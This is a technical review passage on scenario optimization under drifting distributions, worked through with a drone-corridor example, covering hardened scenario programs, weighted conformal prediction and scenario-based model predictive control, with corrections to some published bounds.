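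With α = 0, the probability of no heads is the product of the factors 1 − pᵢ, the same kind of product as in the subset argument. The scenario approach only replaces the number of designs with the number of subsets. For the drone, the two counts are close. There are 500,500 corridors with edges on a 1 cm grid within 5 m of the path, and 237,016 pairs among 689 flights. The guarantees differ more in scope. The scenario certificate covers only the optimal design, while the guarantee from Yan and colleagues covers every design that passes, so the operators could choose among the passing corridors for reasons the program leaves out.

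Each sample can have its own radius, and Yan and colleagues suggest making it proportional to the drift since the sample was taken. If rᵢ = ρᵢ/θ, every sample has the same penalty θ, and the required number of samples is

N ≥ ln(|X|/β) / (2(ε − α − θ)²),

where |X| is the number of designs. This formula contains no limit on age, so it seems to remove the need for a window. The limit comes back through the cost. Take the drone with an error movement of 0.05 mm per flight, β = 10^-6, ε = 10%, α = 2% and θ = 3%. The formula asks for 5,388 flights, and the oldest of them gets a radius of 9 m. The program may discard 107 flights, but the oldest one left would still have a radius of 8.8 m, and no corridor on the 5 m grid could satisfy it.

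Much of that requirement comes from allowing violations. With α = 0, the product form needs 372 flights, and the largest radius is 62 cm. A constant radius of 25 cm achieves the same 10% with 480 flights, by the subset argument. Growing radii make more sense when discarding samples has little downside, because the program will then tend to discard the oldest ones first, as Yan and colleagues expect.

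### Hardened scenario programs

Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, brought hardened constraints into the scenario approach, partly for computational reasons. Sample average approximation must choose which constraints to discard, which generally makes the set of admissible designs non-convex. A scenario program enforces all the constraints and stays convex if the original problem is convex. Their main example of drift comes from power systems, where renewable generation becomes more uncertain as the forecast horizon grows.

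The analysis uses two models of drift. In Model A, a single number ρ bounds the Wasserstein distance between any two of the distributions, including the next one. An old sample is then as informative as a recent one, so there is no reason to drop any data. Model B gives every pair of samples its own bound ρ(i, j). A sliding window makes sense under Model B when the bound grows with the age of the sample.

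Their coupling lemma has the plain constraint on the left, where Yan and colleagues' version has the hardened one. With this change, the lemma is false when stated for an arbitrary design. Suppose every old error is 99 cm, every new one is 101 cm, and the corridor ends at 100 cm. Old errors always satisfy the plain constraint and new ones never do, so the probabilities of satisfying it differ by 1. But the Wasserstein distance is only 2 cm, so with r = 50 cm the lemma would limit that difference to 0.04. The hardened version holds here because the corridor does not contain 99 + 50 cm, which makes the left-hand side zero.

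The repair costs nothing. In the subset argument, the scenarios outside the chosen subset have to satisfy their hardened constraints, so the hardened lemma is the one that the proof needs. It gives

The probability P(V > ε) is at most Σ_I Π_{i∉I} (1 − max(0, ε − ρᵢ/rᵢ)), where the sum runs over subsets I of d samples and the product runs over the samples i not in I.

Shukla and colleagues reach this product too, but the simplified formula in their theorem for convex problems has two further faults. They first replace every penalty with the largest, ρ/r_min, and write

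C(N, d)(1 − ε + ρ/r_min)^(N+1−d).

Only N − d samples remain once d are in the subset, so the exponent should be N − d. This matters little, since it concerns a single factor close to 1. The last step does more damage. Because 1 − z ≤ e^(−z), the power is at most exp(−(N − d)(ε − ρ/r_min)). The published theorem instead has

exp((N + 1 − d)ρ/r_min − ε),

where the number of samples multiplies the penalty but not ε. With this expression the bound can never fall below C(N, d)e^(−ε). For N = 309, d = 2 and ε = 0.1 that is about 43,000, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability. Engineers should work from the product.

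Even with both faults corrected, a single worst-case penalty gives a weaker guarantee than necessary under steady drift, because it treats every flight as if it were as old as the oldest. For the drone with Δ = 10^-4, the best guarantee it gives is 10%, reached with a window of about 475 flights, instead of 7.2%.

### What hardening cost in two experiments

In their first experiment, Shukla and colleagues solve nearly the same problem as the drone's: they look for the shortest interval that contains the next random number with probability 90%. They set ε = 0.1 and β = 10^-4 and use N = 309 samples. This number matches an older explicit formula by Calafiore and Campi, but the exact binomial bound requires only 113. The ordinary scenario program returns an interval with a half-width of 3.25. The first three columns of the table show their results for four hardening radii.

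| Radius r | Half-width | β at ε = 10% | ε needed for β = 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.05 | 0.17 | 12.3% |
| 2.0 | 5.25 | 0.042 | 11.9% |
| 2.2 | 5.45 | 0.011 | 11.4% |
| 2.4 | 5.65 | 0.0028 | 11.0% |

For an interval, the half-width is always 3.25 + r. The hardened intervals are 55% to 74% wider than the original, but their certificates still look much worse. At r = 1.8, the bound allows the certificate to be false for one sample in six.

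The last column gives the risk level ε that would restore β = 10^-4, given the penalty ρ/r that each β implies under the product form. Raising ε by 1 to 2.5 percentage points is enough. Because the experiment holds ε fixed, all of the drift is reflected in β, which makes the method look weaker than it is. Shukla and colleagues do not state the ρ behind these results. The four values of β imply a ρ of about 0.11, although no single ρ reproduces them all.

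The second experiment uses a non-convex program. A controller has eight steps to bring a two-dimensional state from (1, 1) as close as possible to the origin, and its input at each step must be an integer between −5 and 5. The entries of the matrix that governs the motion are uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.02 around their nominal values. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi used the same problem for a fixed distribution.

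As in their theory, the risk level depends on k, the number of scenarios that suffice to reproduce the solution. With a constant radius r, the formula of Shukla and colleagues is

ε(k) = 1 + ρ/r − (β / (N C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)).

Drift adds ρ/r to the fixed-distribution risk level. With N = 1,000 and β = 10^-6, a ρ/r of 0.02 would raise the risk level from 5.4% to 7.4% if six scenarios suffice, and from 7.7% to 9.7% if eleven do. Shukla and colleagues plot ε(k) for several values of ρ and r and find that the curves approach the fixed-distribution curve as ρ/r goes to zero, which follows from the formula. They do not run the controller on systems that have drifted, so the experiment does not test whether the guarantee holds in practice.

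### Choosing the radius

More recent papers have tested hardened scenario programs on shifted data under an easier kind of drift. They assume that all N samples share one distribution and that the distribution in use is within Wasserstein distance μ of it. The standard theory then certifies the hardened program directly, without a sum over ages, and the shift adds μ/r to the risk level. To keep this addition to at most 5 percentage points, the radius r must be at least 20 times μ.

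Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply this to reachable sets, which are regions meant to contain the state of a system at every step of a run. They fitted these regions to 1,000 simulated runs of 25 steps, then tested them on 3,000 runs with slightly shifted means and about 5% more spread in the starting points and disturbances. In all five repetitions, the share of runs that left the regions stayed below the certified level. They caution that the penalty can be large for bigger shifts unless engineers adjust the radius.

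For the drone, a larger radius always improves the certificate, because the interval has two support constraints whatever the radius. The effect is less simple in other designs. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) studies a car park that uses the batteries of parked electric cars as shared storage for nearby households. The manager must schedule energy trades without knowing how much charge will leave with departing cars or how much capacity will remain. A larger radius reduces μ/r, but it can also increase the number of scenarios that affect the schedule, which raises the other part of the risk level.

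Pantazis and colleagues therefore solve the program for 30 radii and keep the one with the lowest total. Choosing the best of 30 certificates after seeing the data would invalidate the confidence level, so they give each candidate a thirtieth of β. This correction has only a small effect because β enters through a logarithm. If the drone's operators compared 30 windows or radii in this way, their 7.2% would rise to about 7.6%.

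They tested the schedules on 40 shifted distributions with 10,000 samples each. On average, the hardened schedule stayed below its certified level. An ordinary schedule violated its constraints far more often and exceeded the level that the hardened one achieved with 2,000 training samples. The average is a lenient test because the certificate covers the worst distribution within the distance μ, and the 40 sampled distributions may not include one close to it.

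## Giving older scenarios less weight

The sliding window gives its 689 flights equal weight and excludes all earlier ones. Letting a flight's influence fade gradually seems more sensible, but weighting the constraints can't achieve this, because a scenario program either imposes a constraint or leaves it out. Multiplying the drone's constraint eᵢ ≤ b by a weight of 0.1 gives 0.1eᵢ ≤ 0.1b, which admits exactly the same corridors. Only a weight of zero makes a difference, because it deletes the constraint.

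Weights can have an effect once the program tolerates some violations. Operators can penalize violations, with smaller penalties for old flights, or discard some flights, preferably old ones. They can also require the corridor to contain a given share of the flights' total weight, which amounts to a weighted quantile. Penalizing and discarding keep a scenario certificate with confidence 1 − β, but at a higher risk level. A weighted quantile bounds the risk only on average over the samples.

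### Pricing violations

Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, let a design violate sampled constraints at a price. For the drone, the program becomes

minimise b − a + κ Σ ξᵢ, subject to a − ξᵢ ≤ eᵢ ≤ b + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where ξᵢ is the distance by which flight i lies outside the corridor and κ is the price per centimetre. Moving an edge inwards by 1 cm saves 1 cm of width and costs κ for every flight outside that edge. With κ = 0.3, each edge moves past three flights, at a cost of 0.9, and stops at the fourth, beyond which the cost would be 1.2.

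The certificate depends on k, the number of flights outside the corridor or exactly on its edge. Here k is eight. If all N scenarios come from one distribution, then with confidence 1 − β, V lies between two limits that depend only on k, N and β. Both limits approach k/N as N grows. Counting only the six flights outside would understate the risk, because the optimisation pushes the edges in as far as it can.

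Relaxation also helps when old and new conditions conflict and no design satisfies every scenario. The relaxed program is still feasible. However, *Scen-Opt* (2026), which describes a toolbox for scenario programs, notes that it may have no minimum if the penalty for violating scenarios is low and the set of designs is unbounded.

Operators can favour recent flights by lowering the penalty for leaving old ones outside. The theorem assumes a single penalty and a fixed distribution, but the subset argument from the sliding-window method still applies. This adaptation, like the risk levels under drift below, is a direct calculation, not a published theorem. The k flights outside or on the edge determine the solution, and the other N − k satisfy it, so k replaces d. Since k is unknown in advance, each of its N possible values gets a confidence budget of β/N. With Δ = 10^-4, β = 10^-6, equal penalties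 and 1,030 flights, k = 8 gives a risk level of about 11%.

Giving old flights less weight makes this worse. Suppose a flight's weight falls by 1% each time a newer flight is added. The weights then add up to 100, and each edge stops where the flights outside it have a total weight of 1/κ, or 3.3. If the errors were steady, about 68 of the 1,030 flights would be outside the corridor. With k near 70, the certified risk level is about 30%, although only about 7% of future flights would leave the corridor. An old flight outside the corridor counts fully towards k, however low its weight, whereas a flight dropped from the window does not count.

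### Discarding old flights first

Deleting flights by age alone only shortens the window, so it needs no correction. A correction is needed when the choice of which flights to delete also depends on the errors, as it would if operators repeatedly compared the two flights at the edges, deleted the older one and solved again.

For a fixed distribution, Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, restate the standard guarantee after r deletions:

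P(V > ε) ≤ C(r + d − 1, r) × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to r + d − 1.

The final design must violate every deleted scenario. The age rule meets this condition because each deletion shrinks the corridor and leaves the deleted flight outside. With 689 flights, four deletions raise the risk level from 2.4% to 3.9%. Romao and colleagues also prove that the factor in front of the sum disappears if the program deletes support constraints in whole batches. For the drone, this means deleting both edge flights at a time, which gives a risk level of 3.6% but prevents the program from choosing between them by age.

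A preference by age also invalidates a simpler bound on the average risk. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, shows that the average violation probability is at most (r + d)/(N + 1), or 0.9% in this example. Like the d/(N + 1) bound without deletions, this bound requires every flight, including the next one, to be equally likely to be deleted or to determine the solution. The age rule violates this condition because the next flight is always the newest.

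With a drift of Δ = 10^-4, the subset argument covers any deletion rule if we count both the subsets of r + d flights and the ways to choose the deleted flights within each subset. Four deletions then raise the drone's certified risk from 7.2% to about 10%. The deletions give the operators a narrower corridor but no extra protection against drift.

### Exponential weights and effective sample size

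The most common way to give older data less weight is exponential weighting, which multiplies each existing sample's weight by a constant forgetting factor λ whenever a new sample arrives. With an unlimited record, the normalised weight of a sample of age a is (1 − λ)λ^(a−1).

Uneven weights make an average noisier. The effective sample size measures this loss:

N_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ², with weights that add up to 1.

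The effective sample size, N_eff, is the number of equally weighted samples whose average would have the same variance as the weighted average. Equal weights on N flights give N_eff = N, and putting all the weight on one flight gives N_eff = 1. For exponential weights, the squared weights sum to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), and N_eff is the reciprocal of that sum. A forgetting factor of λ = 0.99 therefore gives N_eff = 1.99/0.01 = 199, however long the record is.

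The average age under these weights is 1/(1 − λ) = 100 flights. A plain window of 199 flights has the same average age and effective size, so the two are equivalent for estimating an average under steady drift.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any predictive model to build a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. It scores past outcomes by how unusual they are and sets the limit at a quantile of the scores. The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

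For the drone, the score is the distance from the path. With 199 flights and a target α = 5% for the probability of leaving the corridor, the limit is the 190th smallest score, and the corridor extends that far on both sides of the path. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) describes this as a one-variable scenario program that discards the highest scores, here nine.

The 5% is an average over possible samples. Even without drift, one sample in a million gives a corridor whose violation probability exceeds 15.5%, according to an exact formula in Calafiore's paper.

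Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, add weights between 0 and 1 and give the next flight a weight of 1. They divide all the weights by their total, to get w̃ᵢ, and treat the next flight's unknown score as infinite. The limit is the smallest score such that flights at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. Then

P(the next flight leaves the corridor) ≤ α + Σ w̃ᵢ TV(Z, Zⁱ),

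where Z is the whole sequence of flights, including the next one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with flight i and the next flight swapped. The proof, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also sets out, has four steps.

1. Call a flight extreme if its score exceeds the weighted quantile of all the scores, including the next one. Extreme flights have a total weight of at most α.
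2. Swap the next flight with flight i. If the next flight leaves the corridor, the flight now in position i is extreme. This step requires that no past flight weigh more than the next one.
3. The swap changes the probability of any event by at most TV(Z, Zⁱ). The probability that the next flight leaves the corridor is therefore at most the probability that flight i is extreme, plus this distance.
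4. Average over all positions using the weights. By step 1, the first part is at most α.

If the flights are independent, a swap changes only two of them, so the distance is at most twice that between their two distributions. With a drift rate Δ and weights λ^a, drift adds at most 2Δ/(1 − λ) to the risk bound. For Δ = 10^-4 and λ = 0.99 this is 2 percentage points, so a 5% bound becomes 7%. Drift adds the same amount for any target, so a 1% bound would triple to 3%. For targets below 1% there is no finite corridor, because the next flight alone has a hundredth of the total weight.

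Barber and colleagues also consider a sudden break k flights ago and show that exponential weights then lose at most λ^k of coverage. With λ = 0.99, the loss is at most 37 percentage points after 100 flights and 14 after 199. By then, a window of the last 199 flights would contain none from before the break.

Operators need no estimate of Δ to run the method, only to know how much coverage they might lose. They do have to fix the weights in advance, without looking at the errors. (Adjusting the target after each miss is a separate method, which guarantees only a long-run frequency.)

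Barber and colleagues simulated a regression whose coefficients drifted steadily over 2,000 steps, with a 90% coverage target and λ = 0.99. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 83.8% of outcomes. Weighted intervals covered 88.8% and were 15% wider. Fitting the regression with more weight on recent data as well raised coverage to 90.7% and made the intervals narrower than the ordinary ones. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, the three methods covered 85.2%, 89.0% and 89.3% of outcomes, respectively. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping the model up to date. A frozen controller like the drone's can't be updated, so only the weights on the errors can help.

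The swap argument also gives an average guarantee for ordinary scenario programs, with hard constraints and no weights. Replace "extreme" with "support constraint" in the four steps. Among N + 1 flights there are at most d support constraints, so with equal weights

P(the next flight breaks the corridor) ≤ d/(N + 1) + NΔ.

For the drone, this bound is smallest at 141 flights, where it is 2.8%. The learning-theory estimate gave the same two numbers, but only by setting unknown constants to 1, whereas the constants here are exact. Unequal weights would not improve the bound, because they would replace its first term with d times the largest weight, and for any given largest weight, a plain window puts the most weight on recent flights.

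### Triangular weights

By contrast, a plain window is not the best choice for weighted averages. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026) look for the best weights in distributionally robust optimisation, which picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a set. Their set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance R of the weighted record.

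The guarantee assumes a known drift profile θ₁, θ₂, …, where θ_a bounds the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of a sample of age a and the next sample. Steady drift of ρ per step gives θ_a = aρ. If the mean follows a random walk, the typical distance grows like √a, but a bound of that order holds only with high probability, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

Let D = Σ w_a θ_a be the weighted drift. For independent samples from a bounded range, and a sufficiently large radius,

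P(the next distribution lies outside the ball) ≤ exp(−c N_eff (R − D)²),

where c depends on the range. The proof first treats the weighted record as a mixture of equally weighted records of different lengths, which lets N_eff replace N in the known bound on the average sampling error. It then pairs each old sample with one from the next distribution, at an average cost of D. Finally, it uses the fact that changing one sample can move the weighted record only in proportion to that sample's weight.

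The best weights maximise N_eff (R − D)². Under steady drift they are triangular:

w_a proportional to max(0, R/ρ − a).

The weight decreases linearly with age and reaches zero at age R/ρ. When R is 299 times ρ, the best forgetting factor is 0.99, the best window is 199, and the weight reaches zero at age 299.

| Weights | Flights with positive weight | Average age | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
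| Window | 199 | 100 | 199 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.99 | all | 100 | 199 |
| Triangular | 298 | 100 | 224 |

At the same average age, and so the same drift, triangular weights give an effective sample 12.5% larger than either alternative. Keehan and colleagues consider drift profiles proportional to a^η and a more general Wasserstein distance of order p, which penalises long movements more heavily as p grows. They prove that when ηp is between 1 and 2, well-tuned triangular weights are at least as good as both alternatives and reach at least 98% of the best possible value of the objective. Exponential weights do best when ηp is far below 1, because the ideal weights then have a long tail.

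The subset argument for scenario programs gives the same triangular weights, so a sliding-window certificate already discounts evidence linearly with age, even though the program imposes every constraint in full.

But the result of Keehan and colleagues does not certify a scenario program, because it concerns the expected loss over a Wasserstein ball, which has to contain the entire next distribution. A safety margin r can turn this into a bound on violations, but doing so adds R/r to the bound, where R is the ball's radius. With a radius of 5 cm and a margin of 50 cm, that adds 10 percentage points, more than the drone's entire 7.2%. With m > 2 uncertain quantities and p = 1, the sampling error also shrinks only like N_eff^(−1/m).

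Keehan and colleagues tested their method on a newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Each missing unit costs between 3 and 9, depending on the item, and each leftover unit costs 1. A thousand simulated consumers each buy one item or nothing, with probabilities that follow random walks. They ran 3,000 simulations, each giving the seller 100 past periods of demand. With ten items, the weighted ball cut expected costs by about 11% relative to exponential smoothing when the probabilities moved in steps of up to 0.05, and by 15% with steps of up to 0.1. With a single item and little drift, a plain equally weighted average was best. Triangular weights did about as well as the theoretically optimal ones.

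Part of these savings may come from the added robustness rather than the shape of the weights, because the smoothing method optimised against its weighted record without a ball around it. The theory takes the drift profile as given, but in the experiment Keehan and colleagues chose R and ρ by their costs over the last 30 recorded periods, so the bound's confidence level does not apply to the tuned decisions.

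## Re-solving at every step: scenario model predictive control

The drone's corridor has to stay safe for as long as the operators rely on it, so its certificate becomes outdated as the gusts change. A controller that makes a new plan at every step avoids much of this problem, because it needs a guarantee only for the next step and replaces the plan before the environment has changed much.

Engineers call this method model predictive control. Suppose that the operators replace the drone's frozen neural network with a planner. Obstacles now fix the corridor, and the planner chooses a sideways and a vertical correction for each of the next five steps. One cycle goes as follows:

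1. Measure the drone's position.
2. Draw N random sequences of five gusts each.
3. Find the cheapest ten corrections that keep the drone inside the corridor under all N sequences.
4. Apply the first sideways and the first vertical correction, throw away the other eight, and start again.

The third part is a scenario program, and the corrections are the design.

### How many scenarios a step needs

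Calafiore and Fagiano (2012), in *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization*, certify the whole plan and count every decision variable. For the drone, d = 12, with ten corrections and two auxiliary variables, one for the worst-case cost and one for a safeguard described below. At a risk level of 5% and β = 10^-6, the binomial bound requires 710 scenarios at every step.

Most of these variables don't affect the next position, so *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) replaces the number of variables with the support rank of the constraint on the next step. The support rank is the number of decision variables minus the number of independent directions in which they can change without affecting the constraint. The drone's next position depends on two of the ten corrections, so the support rank is 10 − 8 = 2.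 It stays at 2 even if the planner looks twenty steps ahead. A certificate for the next step therefore needs 326 scenarios, as many as the original corridor.

The saving disappears if the operators cover the whole plan step by step. Kariotoglou, Margellos and Lygeros (2014), in *On the computational complexity and generalization properties*, describe a scheme that gives each constraint its own sample and adds up the risk levels and the confidence parameters. With five steps, each gets a risk level of 1% and a β of 2 × 10^-7. Each step then needs 1,831 scenarios, compared with 710 to cover all five steps together.

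A much larger saving comes from bounding the violation probability V only on average over the samples. The exchange argument for fixed distributions already gave the bound d/(N + 1). Schildbach and colleagues obtain it by integrating the binomial bound over all risk levels ν:

E[V] = ∫ P(V > ν) dν ≤ Σ ∫ C(N, i) ν^i (1 − ν)^(N−i) dν, with i from 0 to d − 1 and ν from 0 to 1.

Each integral is the probability of exactly i heads in N tosses of a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With such a coin, all N + 1 possible counts are equally likely, so each integral equals 1/(N + 1). Summing the d integrals gives E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1). For d = 2, this bound equals 5% when N = 39.

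| Guarantee at 5% | Variables counted | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps, with confidence 1 − 10^-6 | 12 | 710 |
| Next step, with confidence 1 − 10^-6 | 2 | 326 |
| Next step, on average over the samples | 2 | 39 |

The value of V for a single plan can be far from the average. With 39 scenarios, V can exceed 5% in 41% of plans and 10% in about 9%. A certificate with β = 10^-6 from the same 39 scenarios would have to allow a risk level of 35%. But the planner uses each plan for only one step and then draws new scenarios, so good and bad draws average out.

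Schildbach and colleagues prove that they do. Whatever has happened so far, the fresh draw keeps the average probability of a violation at the next step to 5% or less. The expected share of steps with a violation is therefore at most 5% over any number of steps. With probability one, the actual share also does not exceed 5% in the long run. These bounds hold even if the drone's positions depend on each other, because the proof takes the current position as given at each step.

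Schildbach and colleagues tested the method over 10,000 steps on a simulated system with two state variables and two inputs, allowing constraint violations in at most 10% of steps. Their rule requires 19 scenarios, and the system violated its constraint in 9.87% of steps. They report that earlier scenario methods would need about 400 scenarios and produce violations in about 0.05% of steps. Those methods are safer, but they use more scenarios to provide protection that the specification does not require. Schildbach and colleagues intend their method for controlling room temperatures and limiting the stress on wind turbine blades, where an occasional violation does little harm.

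With so few scenarios, a single freak sample can make the controller behave erratically. The remedy is to draw more scenarios and discard the most restrictive ones:

| Scenarios drawn | Discarded | Violations | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 9.87% | 3.78 | 0.54 |
| 702 | 50 | 7.37% | 3.75 | 0.44 |
| 1,295 | 100 | 8.06% | 3.72 | 0.42 |
| 5,723 | 500 | 8.74% | 3.68 | 0.37 |

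Discarding 500 scenarios lowers the average cost by less than 3% but its standard deviation by almost a third. It requires about 300 times as many scenarios per step.

### When the distribution moves between steps

Both Schildbach and colleagues and Calafiore and Fagiano assume that the disturbances are independent and come from one distribution throughout, and their simulations keep to that assumption. The averaging proof uses less. At step t it needs the scenarios for the next gust to come from the distribution of that gust, and the following gust may have a completely different one. Suppose that the planner samples from a distribution F_t while the true one is P_t. The total variation inequality then gives

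E[V_t] ≤ d/(N + 1) + TV(F_t, P_t),

and the expected share of violations over the deployment is at most 5% plus the average of these distances. (This extension follows directly from the proof, but Schildbach and colleagues do not state it.)

The speed of the drift does not appear in this bound. Morning and afternoon gusts can have completely different distributions, and the guarantee is still 5% if the planner samples morning gusts in the morning and afternoon gusts in the afternoon. If the planner always samples from the distribution of the previous gust instead, the bound grows by only Δ, which is 0.01 percentage points at a drift rate of 10^-4 per step. The sliding-window certificate had to allow for hundreds of steps of drift at the same rate.

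This response to drift has the smallest penalty, but it requires the planner to know the current distribution, from which the operators have seen at most one gust.

### When fresh scenarios leave no solution

A predictive controller is recursively feasible if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Drawing new scenarios at each step can break this property. Suppose that a drone must stay within 100 cm of its path and can correct its position by at most 30 cm per step. The strongest gust in the current sample pushes it 40 cm to the right. A plan that takes the drone to 90 cm on the right looks acceptable, because 90 − 30 + 40 = 100. The drone arrives at 90 cm, and the next sample includes a gust of 45 cm. Even a full 30 cm correction would leave the drone at 105 cm in that scenario, so the program has no solution.

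Schildbach and colleagues simply assume that this never happens. They consider the assumption reasonable for buildings and suggest soft constraints elsewhere.

Calafiore and Fagiano soften the constraints in their program with a slack variable q, which widens every limit by the same amount. A heavy penalty keeps q close to zero whenever the original program has a solution. In the example, q would be 5 cm and the planner could continue, but the certificate would then cover a corridor of 105 cm, although the obstacles are still at 100 cm. Zieglmeier and colleagues do the same in their data-driven controller and state explicitly that the guarantee then applies to the smallest widened set that makes the problem solvable.

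The slack also raises the average bound to 3/(N + 1), because it is one more variable that affects the next step, so the drone needs 59 scenarios instead of 39. Steps at which the planner widens the corridor must count as possible violations. The overall limit is therefore 5% plus the share of such steps, which nobody knows in advance.

Calafiore and Fagiano add a second safeguard, meant to ensure that the system makes progress towards its target. If the new plan does not lower the worst-case cost enough, the controller continues with the remainder of the old one. This brings some of the ageing back, since the drone may be following a plan that is several steps old. There is also a problem without any drift. The old plan's 95% is a probability from before the latest gusts. If the controller falls back on old plans mainly after bad gusts, the risk at exactly those steps can be well above 5%.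 Their theorem claims at least 95% at every step, but for a plan already under way this holds only as seen from the moment of planning. (The confidence 1 − β, too, applies to one solve, and the chances of a false certificate add up over many.)

Another remedy is to draw all scenarios once, while designing the controller, and derive fixed constraints from them, as Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2016) do in *Stochastic MPC with Offline Uncertainty Sampling*. This makes each step much faster to compute. If engineers can also bound the uncertain quantities, they can tighten the constraints so that a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Because the controller draws no scenarios during operation, an unlucky draw can't break this guarantee.

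This trade-off is attractive when the distribution is fixed. Under drift, it loses the advantage of replanning, because the controller measures a new state at every step but evaluates it using old samples. The operators would have to resample and redo the design whenever the environment had drifted too far.

### Sampling from a forecast

A planner that samples online can take its scenarios from a forecast, a fitted model or a record of past disturbances. A forecast is the most convenient source, because a random number generator can produce as many scenarios as the computer can handle. Drawing more scenarios can make the sampling error as small as the operators like, but it doesn't reduce the error in the forecast.

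Suppose the forecast models sideways gusts as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm, but the true standard deviation is 40 cm. A planner that aims for a 5% probability of leaving the corridor keeps 59 cm between the drone's planned position and either edge. The true probability is 14%, and using a million scenarios would not reduce it. The total variation distance between the two curves is 0.14, so the bound above allows up to 19%.

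Robots moving among pedestrians have to plan using forecasts. In *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, De Groot, Brito and colleagues (2021) use a perception module that predicts each person's position at each future step and how uncertain that position is, and the planner samples from these predictions. Sampling real behaviour would in principle give a guarantee about the real distribution, but collecting such samples during operation is not practical, so they state that their bound applies to the modelled uncertainty.

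Their planner turns each sampled position into a straight line that the robot must not cross. The lines enclose a convex free area, and only the few on its boundary constrain the robot. The planner can therefore drop the others and determine the plan's risk level, under the model, before it optimises. This made it fast enough to steer a real robot among pedestrians.

The method bounds the collision risk separately for each step of the plan. Adding up these risks can greatly overstate the risk of the whole plan. If a pedestrian has a 1% chance of walking into the robot's path and standing there for ten steps, the ten risks sum to 10%, although the chance of a collision is 1%. A planner that uses such sums may find no acceptable path through a crowd and freeze.

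*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) bounds the probability of any collision during the whole plan. Each scenario is a complete set of trajectories for everyone nearby. Because the program is non-convex, its risk level depends on how many scenarios determine the solution. The standard way to find these scenarios is to solve the program again for each scenario, which is too slow for a moving robot. Under a convexity assumption on the solver's iterations, the planner identifies them while it optimises. It also removes some of the most restrictive scenarios beforehand, so that an extreme draw is less likely to leave the robot without a plan.

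Computing times are on the order of 10 milliseconds, compared with about a second for earlier methods that assess the joint risk. In simulations with a mobile robot and a self-driving car, the planner reached its goal faster than planners that bound the risk step by step, and it stayed within the specified collision probability.

Both planners receive a new prediction in every cycle, so they can adjust to any change that the perception module predicts. Neither guarantee covers a change that it doesn't predict. If people start to cross the road differently and the prediction model stays the same, the planners will keep certifying paths against the way people used to cross.

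### Refitting the model

Operators can also keep the forecast up to date by refitting a model to recent data. Micheli and Lygeros (2022), in *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics*, show that this can fail even without drift. They fitted a linear model by least squares to 50 recorded transitions of a simulated system, then planned as if the model were exact. They repeated this for 400 simulated data sets with a risk level of 10%, and the true violation probability exceeded 10% for about 12% of them. More scenarios would not have helped, because every scenario used the same wrong model.

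They solve this by drawing a model along with each disturbance sequence. They resample the 50 transitions with replacement and refit, which gives a different plausible model each time. The guarantee is then that the violation probability is at most 10% for at least 70% of the models. By Markov's inequality, this holds if the violation probability over models and disturbances together is below 0.3 × 10% = 3%. This raises the number of scenarios from 523 to 1,776, and the resulting plans violated the constraints less often.

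The true system does not change during these tests. Drift would make the method harder to use, because only recent data would be informative and the model would remain permanently uncertain. The theory also requires an independent recorded trajectory for each scenario. With a horizon of five steps, 1,776 trajectories amount to 8,880 steps of history, and the oldest data could be badly out of date. The guarantee applies to the distribution of refitted models, and the true system may be among the 30% it does not cover.

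### Reusing recorded disturbances

Using recorded disturbances as scenarios requires no model of the gusts, but we must again choose a window of past data, and the average bound again includes the drift term NΔ. With the last 39 gusts as scenarios and a drift rate of Δ = 10^-4, that term is only 0.4 percentage points.

Recorded gusts also violate the proof's assumption that the scenarios are independent of the planner's starting state, because those gusts have already pushed the drone to that state. Successive plans share 38 of their 39 scenarios, so if the window happens to contain only mild gusts, the planner will underestimate the risk for many steps in a row. A fresh draw would correct the mistake at the next step.

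The controller by Zieglmeier and colleagues samples its own past prediction errors, or residuals. These reflect gusts, sensor noise and errors in the model, so a worn propeller would affect them too. Because consecutive residuals may be correlated, the controller stores only those far enough apart to be roughly independent. It could keep every residual for the simulated Boeing 747 and every third one for the two-tank system.

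Among the experiments covered here, this one is the clearest test of a changing distribution. The adaptive version of the controller flew the Boeing model close to its limits. At each step, it drew 25 scenarios from a buffer of the last 50 residuals, which was empty at the start. The standard deviation of the sensor noise began at 2% of the maximum output, fell to 0.5% after 100 steps and rose to 1% after 200. After 300 steps, a simulated wind began to shift the velocity, eventually by 1 foot per second. The adaptive version violated its constraints 11 times, compared with 97 times for the ordinary version without scenarios under the same noise and wind.

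Zieglmeier and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem covers this result. Even without drift, a guarantee about draws from the buffer is of little use by itself, because the controller knows all 50 entries and could impose them all as constraints.

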